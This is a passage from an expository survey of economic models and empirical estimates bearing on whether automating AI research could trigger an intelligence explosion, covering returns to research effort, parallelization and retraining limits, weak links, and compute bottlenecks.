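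Whether and when an explosion happens depends on how fast the ceiling rises, and Trammell distinguishes three cases. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the supply of research effort grows, the standard result still holds. If it improves more slowly than research effort grows but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation can raise the growth rate without making it climb indefinitely.

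To get a rough sense of the size of the effect, suppose again that λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, that A initially triples every year, and that the ceiling limits research from the start.

| Rise in the ceiling for each 1% rise in A | Growth exponent, p | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 1.2 | infinite after about 4.5 years |
| 0.8% | 1.08 | infinite after 11.4 years |
| 0.67% | 1 | A keeps tripling every year |

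If the ceiling rose even more slowly, growth would slow down. So a fairly small shortfall in parallelization would more than double the wait, and a shortfall of a third would end the acceleration.

Trammell gives two reasons to expect such a ceiling in AI research. The one that is harder to overcome is that experiments have serial depth: some computations can't begin until others have finished. More chips allow more experiments at once, but they don't shorten any single experiment. Trying every possible model at once is impossible. Even if each of a model's ten trillion parameters could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power of ten trillion possible models, and light would need vastly longer than the age of the universe to cross a device that could store them all. Faster chips would shorten each experiment, but a software intelligence explosion excludes faster chips by definition,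 so the remaining option is software improvements that reduce the number of steps an experiment needs.

The other reason is coordination. A million AI researchers have to avoid repeating one another's work, learn from one another's results and divide the promising ideas sensibly among themselves. Trammell expects the switch to machine researchers to improve coordination greatly, because machines can copy what they have learned. But that improvement would happen only once, and if the workforce kept growing, the added difficulty of coordinating it would eventually offset the gain.

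Automation could also speed up research in ways that don't depend on the number of researchers. AI systems may develop better judgement about which experiments to run, and develop it much faster than people do. They presumably won't leave to found rival companies, which seriously slows innovation in some growth models. Developers could in time build a team of AI systems that thinks in more varied ways than any human team. At present AI teams are less varied than human ones, because copies of one model share its biases. Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr.

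Trammell still thinks that automated research will probably produce a technological explosion, but he argues that the usual evidence for one is incomplete. A value of r above 1 no longer guarantees an explosion on fixed inputs, though a value below 1 still rules one out. This is a fair criticism of the standard model, but it concerns a number that hardly anyone has yet tried to measure. Historical data help little because they come from workforces that were probably too small to hit the ceiling.

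An experiment that Trammell suggests could provide better evidence. It would give increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and measure how far each group gets in a fixed time. Since every group would start from the same point, the comparison would separate the efficiency lost by working in parallel from the growing difficulty of the problem. It would also show at what group size extra agents begin to duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools raise that size.

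### The time needed to retrain models

The equation also leaves out the time it takes to produce each generation of models. In early 2025, training a leading model took about three months. If each generation improves only modestly on the last, delays of that length could suppress the acceleration.

Forethought replies that some improvements don't need a full training run. Developers can give a model better tools, better instructions or a short period of extra training. When a full run is needed, they can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten it. If algorithms become 30 times more efficient, a developer could make the next run a third as long and still train the model with ten times as much effective computing power. Developers already choose the length of a run by weighing an earlier finish against a better model, and rapid progress would favour finishing early.

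A companion research note, Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), estimates how much this compromise slows acceleration. Its central guess is that, without retraining, software must double five times before the pace of progress doubles, which corresponds to the growth exponent of 1.2 in the example above. Retraining adds a sixth doubling, which developers use to halve the length of the training run rather than to improve the model. Acceleration therefore takes about 20 per cent longer. The effect is much greater if the explosion would otherwise be very fast. If one doubling of software would have been enough to double the pace, retraining raises the requirement to two.

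That estimate assumes that training runs have been getting shorter for some time before AI takes over the research. If automation arrives suddenly, the first runs are still long and the delay is larger. The note explores this with a spreadsheet in which software progress is already about ten times as fast as in 2025. It gives these times from full automation to the point where the equations diverge:

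| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Retraining roughly doubles the wait if the first training run takes a month and triples it if the run takes 100 days. Forethought therefore concludes that an explosion is unlikely to take less than ten months unless training runs are already much shorter by then or improvements that don't require retraining turn out to be large.

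The spreadsheet's assumptions favor an intelligence explosion more than the objection's do. It splits computing power equally between research and training, but it assumes that one model can keep training indefinitely and adopt better algorithms as they appear. Developers who had to train each generation from scratch would wait longer, because they would lose the benefit of earlier training and couldn't use a new model until its training finished.

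Both replies also depend on training runs that keep getting shorter. The research note assumes that developers can finish training sooner by splitting it across enough chips, and says that retraining could slow an explosion much more if they can't. This is Trammell's problem of serial depth again, because a training run updates the model in a long sequence of steps, each starting from the result of the previous one. Runs can keep getting shorter if better algorithms keep reducing the number of steps, in which case retraining only delays the explosion. If the number of steps stops falling, the generation time can't drop below some minimum, and growth can't follow the equation to infinity.

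## Growth models of an automated economy

Growth could also explode without self-improving software. If machines could do all the work people now do, including making machines, the economy could grow as fast as its machines multiplied. Economists have studied this possibility with ordinary growth theory. In the simplest model, growth doesn't depend on better algorithms or cheaper chips once the machines exist.

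*Capital* means machines, buildings, computers and anything else an economy makes in order to produce other things. Capital alone doesn't bring lasting growth today, because a factory that doubles its machines without hiring anyone soon has idle machines. The *elasticity of substitution* (σ, or sigma) measures how easily one input can replace another. When it is below 1, the scarcer input limits output. According to the review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023, revised 2025), the elasticity between capital and labour is currently no higher than 1. Lasting growth therefore depends on technology that makes each worker more productive. This technology has improved by about 2 per cent a year in rich countries since the Industrial Revolution.

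### Machines that build machines

Suppose instead that machines can replace workers completely. Output is then

Y = A × K + B × L

where K is the number of machines, L is the number of workers, and B is what one worker produces. A is what one machine produces in a year, measured in new machines. If A is 0.6, the owners reinvest half of what the machines produce, and 5 per cent of the machines wear out each year, the stock grows by 25 per cent a year and doubles about every three years. Technology stands still in this example. The same kind of machine just keeps making copies of itself.

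If the machines also improve, growth speeds up. Doubling A to 1.2 raises the growth rate from 25 to 55 per cent. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, call this a "Type I" growth explosion, in which the growth rate rises without limit but is always finite. A "Type II" explosion is a singularity, in which output becomes infinite in finite time. Trammell and Korinek adopted both labels in an early version of their review.

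With steady technological progress, automating production alone leads only to a Type I explosion, which may be slow. If A improves by 2 per cent a year, it takes 35 years to double. The most dramatic change is the initial jump in growth from 2 per cent to 25 per cent. Trammell and Korinek regard such a jump as a robust result across the models they review. The result doesn't rest on any past growth curve, but it does assume that machines can do all the work and quickly produce enough to cover their own replacement.

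Even if the machines were expensive at first, rising wages would eventually make them worth building, as long as someone could build them at some price. If a machine cost ten times as much as the worker it replaced, and wages rose by 2 per cent a year, it would break even after about 116 years. This version does assume a trend, since wages have to keep rising, but ordinary growth is enough.

### Automating research as well

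Automating research while people still do the production is less certain to accelerate growth. The supply of workers then limits output, so the economy can add research machines only as fast as its technology improves. This is the same loop as in the software models, and growth accelerates only if the returns to research effort, r, exceed 1. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that r is about a third for the economy as a whole.

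Even with returns that low, automated research could bring a temporary burst of progress. The review estimates that the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers, if software were as capable and efficient as the brain. The burst might last long enough to produce machines that could take over the rest of the work.

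Acceleration is easier to achieve if capital also does much of the production. Let α (alpha) be the share of national income that goes to capital, which is about a third today, and suppose that σ is exactly 1. When technology doubles, output rises, some of the extra output becomes new capital, and the new capital raises output again. By the end of this process, the capital stock has grown by a factor of 2^(1/(1 − α)), which is 2.8 when α is a third. If machines do all the research, research effort can rise 2.8-fold too. Trammell and Korinek's condition for a finite-time singularity then simplifies to

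r > 1 − α

| What limits production | α | Returns to research needed |
|---|---|---|
| Workers, whom machines can't replace | 0 | above 1 |
| Workers and capital, in today's proportions | 0.33 | above 0.67 |
| Mostly capital | 0.67 | above 0.33 |
| Capital, plus natural resources with a 5% share | 0.95 | above 0.05 |
| Capital alone | 1 | anything above 0 |

In the software-only example, progress slowed when r was 0.8. The same returns would be enough for an explosion in an economy that reinvests its output, even at today's capital share. If machines do everything, modeled output reaches infinity no matter how steeply ideas get harder to find, because the machines keep multiplying and more of them can work on ideas.

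Growth could explode even if people kept a large part of the work. In an example from Aghion and colleagues, machines do half the tasks in production and half of those in research, and growth explodes if a 1 per cent improvement in technology raises output by more than half a per cent. This result depends on σ being at least 1.

### Weak links

Many economists expect AI to have much smaller effects. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes this largely to their belief in weak links. A σ below 1 means that the tasks in a chain are all essential, so the weakest link limits the whole.

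History gives some support to this view. Machines have been taking over tasks for 200 years, which should have raised growth if σ were 1, but growth stayed roughly steady through the twentieth century. Aghion and colleagues explain this with the economist William Baumol's "cost disease". As farming became more productive, food became cheaper and farming shrank as a share of the economy, so growth came to depend on services that improve slowly. Computers have followed a similar path, with office workers' productivity rising much less than the computing power available to them. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Charles Jones, who devised the equation behind the software models, as saying that a desk now holds roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s.

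If production requires tasks in fixed proportions, the tenfold limit from Thorstad's bottleneck objection applies to the whole economy. When machines take over nine of ten equally long tasks, all the workers can move to the tenth, which raises output tenfold but no further.

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses a σ of 0.3 for the American economy and calculates that if AI did all cognitive work infinitely well, and that work accounted for a third of GDP, output would rise by less than a fifth. This holds the output of all other tasks constant, so it leaves out the workers who would move to them. Such workers produced the entire gain in the ten-task example. If the workers who moved doubled the labour on the remaining tasks, and the equipment there doubled too, output would rise to about 2.4 times its original level.

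Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies the same reasoning to a laboratory with a fixed budget. In the main example, machines start with a third of the spending and σ is one half. The table shows how much faster research could be if machines became infinitely good at every task they did.

| Share of researchers' current tasks that machines take over | Greatest possible speed-up |
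|---|---|
| none | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |
| 100% | no limit |

How many tasks are automated therefore matters more than how intelligent the machines are. The "country of geniuses in a datacenter" described by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, could not make research ten times faster if people still had to do more than about half of their current tasks. The possible speedup is smaller in fields that need microscopes, telescopes or particle accelerators, because AI doesn't improve these instruments without limit.

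A σ of one half is close to the median in a study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields. However, that study measured how the contributions of different people combine, so it is only indirect evidence about people and machines. Jones adds a "double bottleneck", because the economy needs progress in many fields at once. Much better software would do little for overall productivity if energy, medicine and construction barely improved.

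### How fast the limit moves

These limits apply to a fixed set of automated tasks, and they rise as machines take over more tasks. The next table, derived from Aghion and colleagues' equations, shows the most that a given workforce could produce with unlimited machines, compared with what it would produce if people did every task.

| Tasks automated | Fixed proportions (σ = 0) | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
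|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 times | 27 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 720 times | 10,000 times |
| 99.9% | 1,000 times | 19,000 times | 1 million times |

If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, growth is steady and exponential. If that fraction is 10 per cent, the limit on output rises by 11 per cent a year with fixed proportions and by 23 per cent a year when σ is one half. Growth accelerates if the fraction increases, and the limit disappears if machines take over the last task.

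The supply of machines also has to keep up with advances in automation. If tasks become automatable faster than the economy can build machines, people keep doing some tasks that machines could do. While this shortage of machines lasts, each new machine adds to output without needing another worker, so the economy behaves like a fully automated one.

Jones and Tonetti simulate two rates of automation. The first continues the pattern of American business since 1950, in which machines improved at their tasks 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. Growth rises from 2 per cent to only 2.5 per cent by 2075, but in the main version of this scenario it continues to rise slowly towards 19 per cent a year. In the second simulation, the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, with machines improving 9.5 points a year faster than people. Growth approaches 10 per cent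 by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks.

Both simulations take their parameters from past data, and the data are unreliable. Jones and Tonetti estimated the past spread of automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when, a step they call "heroic". Halving those estimates cuts the 3.6-point gap to 0.1. More fundamentally, neither simulation considers AI that learns to do most human work within a few years, which would be faster than any automation in the past data. For this reason, Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040 (*Weak links and limits to economic growth*, 2026).

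Growth also depends on which tasks stay human. Jones and Tonetti's examples include caring for a patient with dementia, teaching kindergarten, playing professional sport and rewiring an old building. Only the rewiring has much to do with making machines. Trammell and Korinek point out that if machines could do all the work of producing capital, capital could multiply rapidly even while labour still limited consumption. GDP might then understate how fast factories and data centres were growing.

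So far, economic statistics show little sign of any of this. The economist William Nordhaus devised tests for an approaching singularity, such as whether growth is rising and whether information technology is a rapidly growing share of capital. The economy failed most of them, and Trammell and Korinek describe an update to 2025 with the same result. These results are evidence against an explosion already under way in production, but weaker evidence against one that starts in research, which could go a long way before it affected GDP.

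### Research sectors that help one another

The models above treat research as a single activity. In a paper on automating AI research, Davidson and colleagues instead model a network of research sectors in which progress in one makes research in the others more productive. Better chips can run more AI researchers to improve the software, and better software makes more AI researchers available to work on chips.

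As a simplified example, suppose that each doubling of AI research effort brings 0.6 of a doubling in software efficiency and 0.5 of a doubling in chip efficiency. Neither sector could keep accelerating alone, but together they produce 1.1 doublings of effort for each doubling that goes in, so progress speeds up.

A sector can contribute to acceleration even if AI does very little of its research. Trammell and Korinek put r for semiconductors at about 5, which means that doubling all chip research doubles efficiency about five times. If AI does 5 per cent of that research and σ is 1, doubling the AI workforce yields about a quarter of a doubling in efficiency. Added to a return of 0.8 from software, this gives a total of 1.05, just enough for acceleration.

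Davidson and colleagues add an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In their simulation, AI fully automates software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, and a singularity follows within six years. The result depends on several assumptions:

| Assumption | Where it comes from |
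|---|---|
| AI can do all software research | Stipulated at the start |
| AI does 5% of the work in other sectors | Stipulated at the start |
| Progress in one sector helps research in others | The model's account of cause and effect |
| Extra output pays for extra research | The model's account of cause and effect |
| The numbers that set the pace | Trends in AI progress |
| Remaining human tasks don't stop the process | Automation has to keep spreading fast enough |

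The model uses the trends as parameters, and the six-year figure is especially sensitive to them. If everything in the model ran at half the speed, the wait would be twelve years, but growth would still explode. An error in the strength of the loops would be more serious, because growth might then not explode at all. The six years also exclude the time needed to fully automate software research, since the simulation starts from that point.

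### Resources, construction and rules

Energy and materials leave a lot of room for growth. According to Trammell and Korinek, people use energy at less than 1/5,000 of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. Rare-earth metals are widespread in the Earth's crust at low concentrations, so they shouldn't permanently hold back growth as long as there is enough energy to extract them. But a factor of 5,000 is only about twelve doublings, so if the economy and its energy use doubled every year, it would need all the sunlight reaching the Earth's surface after about twelve years.

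Resources could slow growth well before then. In a fully automated economy with steady technological progress, a 5 per cent resource share would turn an explosion into exponential growth. Growth would still be very fast, since the rate of progress that now supports 2 per cent a year would support about 27 per cent. If resources are harder to replace than this assumes, growth eventually depends on how quickly people learn to use them more efficiently. Studies usually find that energy is much harder to replace in the short run than in the long run, which is a particular problem for an explosion that takes only a few years. Trammell and Korinek still expect a substantial period of acceleration before resources limit growth.

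The equations also leave out the construction times that Thorstad raised, because in them new capital starts producing as soon as someone has paid for it. Factory owners had to reorganise their buildings when they switched from steam to electric motors, and the blog survival8 (2026) notes that changes of this kind have taken decades. Robots could build faster than people, but probably not instantly. If an automated industrial complex needed two years to build two copies of itself, the economy would grow by 73 per cent a year. That growth would be extraordinary, but it would never reach infinity if each round of construction took the same time.

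Regulation could create weak links that better AI can't remove. If tasks came in fixed proportions, a law that reserved 1 per cent of essential tasks for people would limit the increase in output to a hundredfold. Planning rules and safety tests can also set a minimum time for each round of construction. These limits depend more on politics than on technology, because governments could relax the rules and might do so if a rival economy were growing much faster.

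Companies might also lose the incentive to innovate. An inventor profits from an invention only until someone else produces a better one, and if better ones arrive faster and faster, that period shrinks towards zero. In one of Aghion and colleagues' models, partly automating research slows growth for this reason. The argument applies to research that companies pay for out of the profits from each invention, and is weaker where governments fund the research or where one company owns the whole chain of improvements.

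## Estimates of the returns to AI research

In the standard model, fully automated research on a fixed stock of chips speeds up if r, the returns to research effort, is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. Nobody can yet measure r where AI systems do all the research, so economists estimate it from past research by humans.

### How to estimate r

Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Suppose efficiency doubles every eight months and research effort doubles every year. In two years, efficiency doubles three times and effort doubles twice, so r is 1.5. If effort actually doubles every six months, it doubles four times in those two years, and r is only 0.75. The same progress in AI then implies a slowdown after automation instead of an explosion.

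The division works only if growth is steady, because only then does efficiency in Jones's equation grow exactly r times as fast as effort. It underestimates r if progress is speeding up and overestimates it if progress is slowing down. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) consider steady growth a reasonable assumption for the past, because algorithms have improved fairly smoothly, but they don't expect it to hold if AI begins to accelerate its own development.

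Steady growth also makes it impossible to estimate λ and β separately. When effort and efficiency both grow exponentially, every pair of values with the right ratio fits the data equally well, so the data can't show how strongly progress would accelerate.

### Chips, farms and the American economy

The best-known estimates come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues compared research effort with results. They found that research productivity had fallen in chips, farming and medicine, so steady progress took more and more researchers. They estimated that the research effort behind Moore's law rose eighteenfold. That is about 4.2 doublings of effort for about 21 doublings in the number of transistors on a chip, which makes r about 5.

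The American economy as a whole has a much lower r. Between 1948 and 2014, its productivity (output from given amounts of labour and capital) grew by 1.41 per cent a year, while research effort grew by 5.15 per cent. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 0.27, close to the 0.32 that Bloom and colleagues reached by a slightly different method.

In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) fitted a statistical model to the same data and got 0.25. They found that effort and productivity had risen so closely together that 67 years of data were only about as informative as three for separating λ from β. The data also could not rule out that research effort had no effect on productivity.

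One possible reason is that the study measured the wrong effort. Bloom and colleagues estimated the number of researchers by dividing investment in intellectual property by the average earnings of highly educated men, and much of that investment may have little to do with national productivity. Erdil and colleagues think a similar criticism applies to the other fields in the study. The criticism therefore weakens both the case for a low r in the wider economy and some of the evidence Thorstad uses to argue that ideas get harder to find.

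### Estimates for software

Erdil and colleagues also estimated r for five kinds of software. These include SAT solvers, which check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once; linear programming, which finds the best way to allocate limited resources; and reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error.

| Field | Period | r by simple division | r from the fitted model | 90% range |
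|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Chess (the program Stockfish) | 2013–2024 | 2.4 | 0.83 | about 0.6 to 1.1 |

Only the chess estimate uses a detailed history. Stockfish's developers recorded its strength at more than 250 points in time, and Erdil and colleagues measured effort by the number of tests the developers ran each day. Efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and testing by 23 per cent, and dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4. The fitted model, which doesn't assume steady growth, gives an r about a third as large, which is below 1.

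The other four fields each had only one average growth rate for efficiency, and the study measured effort by counting published authors. One growth rate can't determine three unknown numbers, so the researchers began with a deliberately vague guess, centred on an r of 1 and ranging from about 0.03 to 37, and updated it using that rate. In computer vision and reinforcement learning, the results are close to those from simple division. Simple division worked well for the American economy, but if AI research is more like Stockfish, these values could be much too high.

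The highest estimate also relies on Moore's law. A comparison of old and new SAT solvers had concluded that better algorithms contributed at least as much as better hardware. Erdil and colleagues turned this into a number by assuming that hardware efficiency had doubled every two years.

Forethought used these results in its 2025 report and added a rough estimate for algorithms in general. The median improvement across many families of algorithms was 28 per cent a year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 per cent a year, which gives an r of about 4. Forethought advises taking this figure "with an especially large grain of salt".

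Forethought's best guess of r for AI software was between 1 and 4. This is higher than the estimate of 1.4 for computer vision because studies of training efficiency leave out improvements made after training, such as giving models better tools, and new abilities that earlier models didn't have however much was spent on them. Forethought thought each of these might raise r by up to a factor of two. It then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had a growing supply of computing power and researchers in a software intelligence explosion would not. Both adjustments are judgements rather than measurements, and the threshold of 1 is near the middle of the final range.

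*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) applies the paper-counting method to computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Its central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90 per cent range for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, while the ranges for the other two fields extend well below 1.

They also estimated r from research effort at one company, OpenAI. Between 2022 and 2025, its spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of training language models roughly tripled each year. If computing power accounts for two-thirds of research effort and staff for one-third, effort grew about 3.2-fold a year and r is about 0.96. If only staff count, r is about 1.3.

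*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives the most recent estimate of r, 1.07, with a 95 per cent range of 0.45 to 2.52. Together, the estimates for AI make an r above 1 quite plausible, but they are too uncertain to show more than that.

### Ten times faster in a year and a half

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, calculate what Ho and Whitfill's values would mean if they continued to hold after full automation. The paper's many authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as staff from OpenAI and Anthropic. The calculation goes as follows:

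1. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so r is about 1.4.
2. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the pace of progress by 2^(1.40 − 1.01), or about 1.31. The next doubling therefore takes about 76 per cent as long as the last.
3. The pace becomes ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings.
4. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months.

By then, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. In the equation, infinity follows less than two months later, at about 19 months. (Li and colleagues get 16.65 months from the same figures because in their version the pace already rises during the first doubling.)

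The result assumes that AI systems do all the research, that the effective workforce grows in proportion to efficiency, and that λ and β don't change. It also leaves out delays from training new models and from shortages of computing power or data.

The timing depends heavily on λ, which the data constrain only weakly. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, as if researchers helped one another more than they got in the way. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic and hope only that the ratio λ/β is still roughly right. If r stays at about 1.4 but λ is 0.6, as in the earlier examples, the tenfold speed-up takes about 37 months. Efficiency also has to improve about a millionfold first, compared with about 360-fold in the original calculation, which leaves far more opportunity to reach a limit.

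The length of the speed-up also depends on the starting pace. A first doubling of 4.5 months means efficiency grows more than sixfold a year. If it only triples each year, the first doubling takes 7.6 months and the speed-up takes about 29 months instead of 17.

However, the calculation starts from today's pace of progress and leaves out the sudden increase in the workforce that automation would bring, which could shorten the wait considerably. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. AI systems have used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours, so the same computers could do the daily work of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. This assumes that systems as good as human experts would need no more computing power than current ones.

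### How reliable are the measurements?

Even the growth rate of efficiency is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates ranging from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. The table shows the value of r that each estimate would imply if research effort doubled or tripled every year, roughly as the staff of leading AI companies has. Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which a language model learns to predict text.

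| Growth in efficiency per year | What the estimate covers | r if effort doubles each year | r if effort triples each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining small models | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining the largest models | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | Pretraining in general | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of development | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | All stages of development | 3.3 | 2.1 |

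Progress after automation could fade quickly or accelerate sharply, depending on which estimates are right. A software intelligence explosion happens in 49 per cent of the simulations in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. It happens in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest growth in efficiency and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing this growth rate would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the model's other inputs combined.

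Most of these studies measure how much computing power it takes to train a model, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how much it takes to run each one. These two requirements may fall at different rates.

Research effort is just as hard to measure. Language models use residual connections, which let information skip some of a network's layers and owe a lot to computer vision research. Counting only papers about language therefore misses some of the work that improved these models, and a count of one company's staff leaves out academic research. Ho and Whitfill suspect that including academic research would raise r, because it has probably grown more slowly than the companies have. If total effort grew more slowly than the measured part, each doubling of effort produced more progress than the estimates suggest.

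Growth in computing power, by contrast, probably biases many of the estimates upward. Some of the best ideas, such as the transformer design behind modern language models, bring large gains only in large models. Estimates that attribute all this progress to people overstate how productive research labour was. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if computing power accounts for two-thirds of research effort and stops growing, the effective returns fall to a third of their estimates, and all are then below 1.

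Companies could settle some of these questions by publishing how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems. According to Cunningham and colleagues, almost no public information exists on how much they spend running AI systems.

### Does this bring extrapolation back?

A critic could object that these estimates depend on past growth just as Kurzweil's do. The equation describes causes, but the number that determines whether the result is an explosion or a slowdown comes from a decade of rapid growth, and the forecast assumes that this number will stay the same.

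The two methods make different predictions about what would happen if AI companies stopped hiring and buying chips, and AI gave their researchers no help. Someone who extends the efficiency curve would expect progress to continue at the same pace, while someone who uses Jones's equation would expect it to slow. If β were 0.4, each doubling of efficiency would take 32 per cent longer than the one before. The argument therefore uses past data to estimate a parameter, without assuming that the past trend will continue.

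It still assumes that a ratio measured under one set of conditions will hold under another. In efficiency alone, the extrapolation is not very large. Efficiency in computer vision doubled about 13 times between 2012 and 2022, and the tenfold calculation needs about nine more doublings. The computer vision figures also imply that the number of authors grew roughly 600-fold in that decade, which is close to how much the automated workforce would grow over nine doublings.

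The conditions would be very different, though. The nine doublings would take 17 months rather than several years, AI systems would replace human researchers, and the supply of chips would stop growing. Ho and Whitfill point out that economists designed the equation for an economy whose inputs and productivity grow by a few per cent a year. It may be the wrong equation for a workforce that grows by orders of magnitude in a few years, because it leaves out Trammell's ceiling on how many researchers can usefully work at once.

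The returns might also decline as software improves. Suppose r starts at 1.4 and falls by 0.05 with every doubling of efficiency, and researchers never duplicate one another's work. Progress then speeds up for eight doublings, which improve efficiency 256-fold, but it peaks at only about 2.7 times its starting pace. Like Chalmers, Forethought doubts that the limit on software lies just above the human level. It says the first systems able to do all AI research will probably need far more computing power for training than a human brain uses while growing up, which should leave plenty of room for improvement. This suggests that the limit is high, but not that r will stay above 1 until software gets close to it.

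How much this matters depends on how far r is from the threshold. An r of 5, as in the chip industry, could fall by 80 per cent before reaching 1, but Ho and Whitfill's central estimates could fall by only 17 to 47 per cent. A moderate error in r can change the forecast from an explosion to a slowdown, whereas a similar error in the growth rate used to extend Moore's law usually changes only the predicted date. Assuming a constant ratio is easier to defend than extending a curve because there is a causal reason for the assumption, but the conclusion is at least as sensitive to mistakes.

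r can also be tested by experiment, unlike a growth curve. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and comparing how much they improve the software, or testing whether methods that work in small models also work in large ones. The most informative tests would need enough chips to train a leading model, which only a few organisations have.

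## Estimates of how much AI research depends on computing power

Researchers find out what works in AI mainly by training models and measuring how well they perform, which takes chips. Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and 100,000 chips for experiments, or 100 chips each. If it replaces them with a million AI researchers and buys no more chips, each gets a tenth of a chip, and a test that used to take a day takes 1,000 days. The AI researchers could take turns using the chips, but most of them would be waiting at any given time.

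Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats AI research's dependence on computing power as one of the best objections to an explosion driven by software alone. A sceptic can accept that clever researchers would waste less computing power, but argue that once the waste was gone, ideas would keep getting harder to find, each new idea would take more experiments, and progress would slow. If so, an explosion would need a growing supply of chips. Either the past growth in computing power would have to continue, in which case the argument again relies on extrapolating a trend, or AI would have to speed up chip-making too, where each cycle of improvement can take years.

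### Can researchers replace chips?

The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, this time between researchers and experimental compute, the computing power that tests research ideas. Extra researchers can make up for missing chips if σ is above 1, for instance by thinking harder about which experiments to run, but only up to a point if it is below 1. Economists usually combine two such inputs with the formula

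Research effort = (½ × Kᵨ + ½ × Lᵨ)^(1/ρ), where Kᵨ and Lᵨ stand for K^ρ and L^ρ, and ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is experimental compute, L is the number of researchers, and the two start out equally important. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L. The table shows how much research effort rises if K stays fixed.

| σ | 100 times as many researchers | 10,000 times | 1 million times | Unlimited researchers |
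|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 times | 2,550 times | 250,000 times | no limit |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times | no limit |
| 0.83 | 6 times | 15 times | 24 times | 32 times |
| 0.7 | 3.7 times | 4.8 times | 5 times | 5 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |

The value of 0.7 is an estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing. Epoch AI researchers have used it to argue that a software explosion could die out before efficiency rises even tenfold.

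A ceiling on research effort does more than limit the top speed, since rising difficulty then slows progress down. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what an explosion on fixed chips would require in each case:

- If σ is above 1, r has to be above 1, as in the standard model.
- If σ is exactly 1, r has to be above 1 divided by labour's share of research effort, which means above 3 if that share is the one-third that Ho and Whitfill assumed.
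- If σ is below 1, ideas have to get easier to find as software improves. Human researchers could then set off an explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

### Evidence from wages and chip prices

Whitfill and Wu then try to estimate σ from the choices of four AI companies: DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. Computing power became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. A company that can easily replace people with chips should respond by buying much more computing power per employee, while one that needs both in fixed proportions should hardly change the mix. In the model, when wages double relative to the price of computing power, computing power per employee quadruples if σ is 2 but rises by only 41 per cent if σ is one half.

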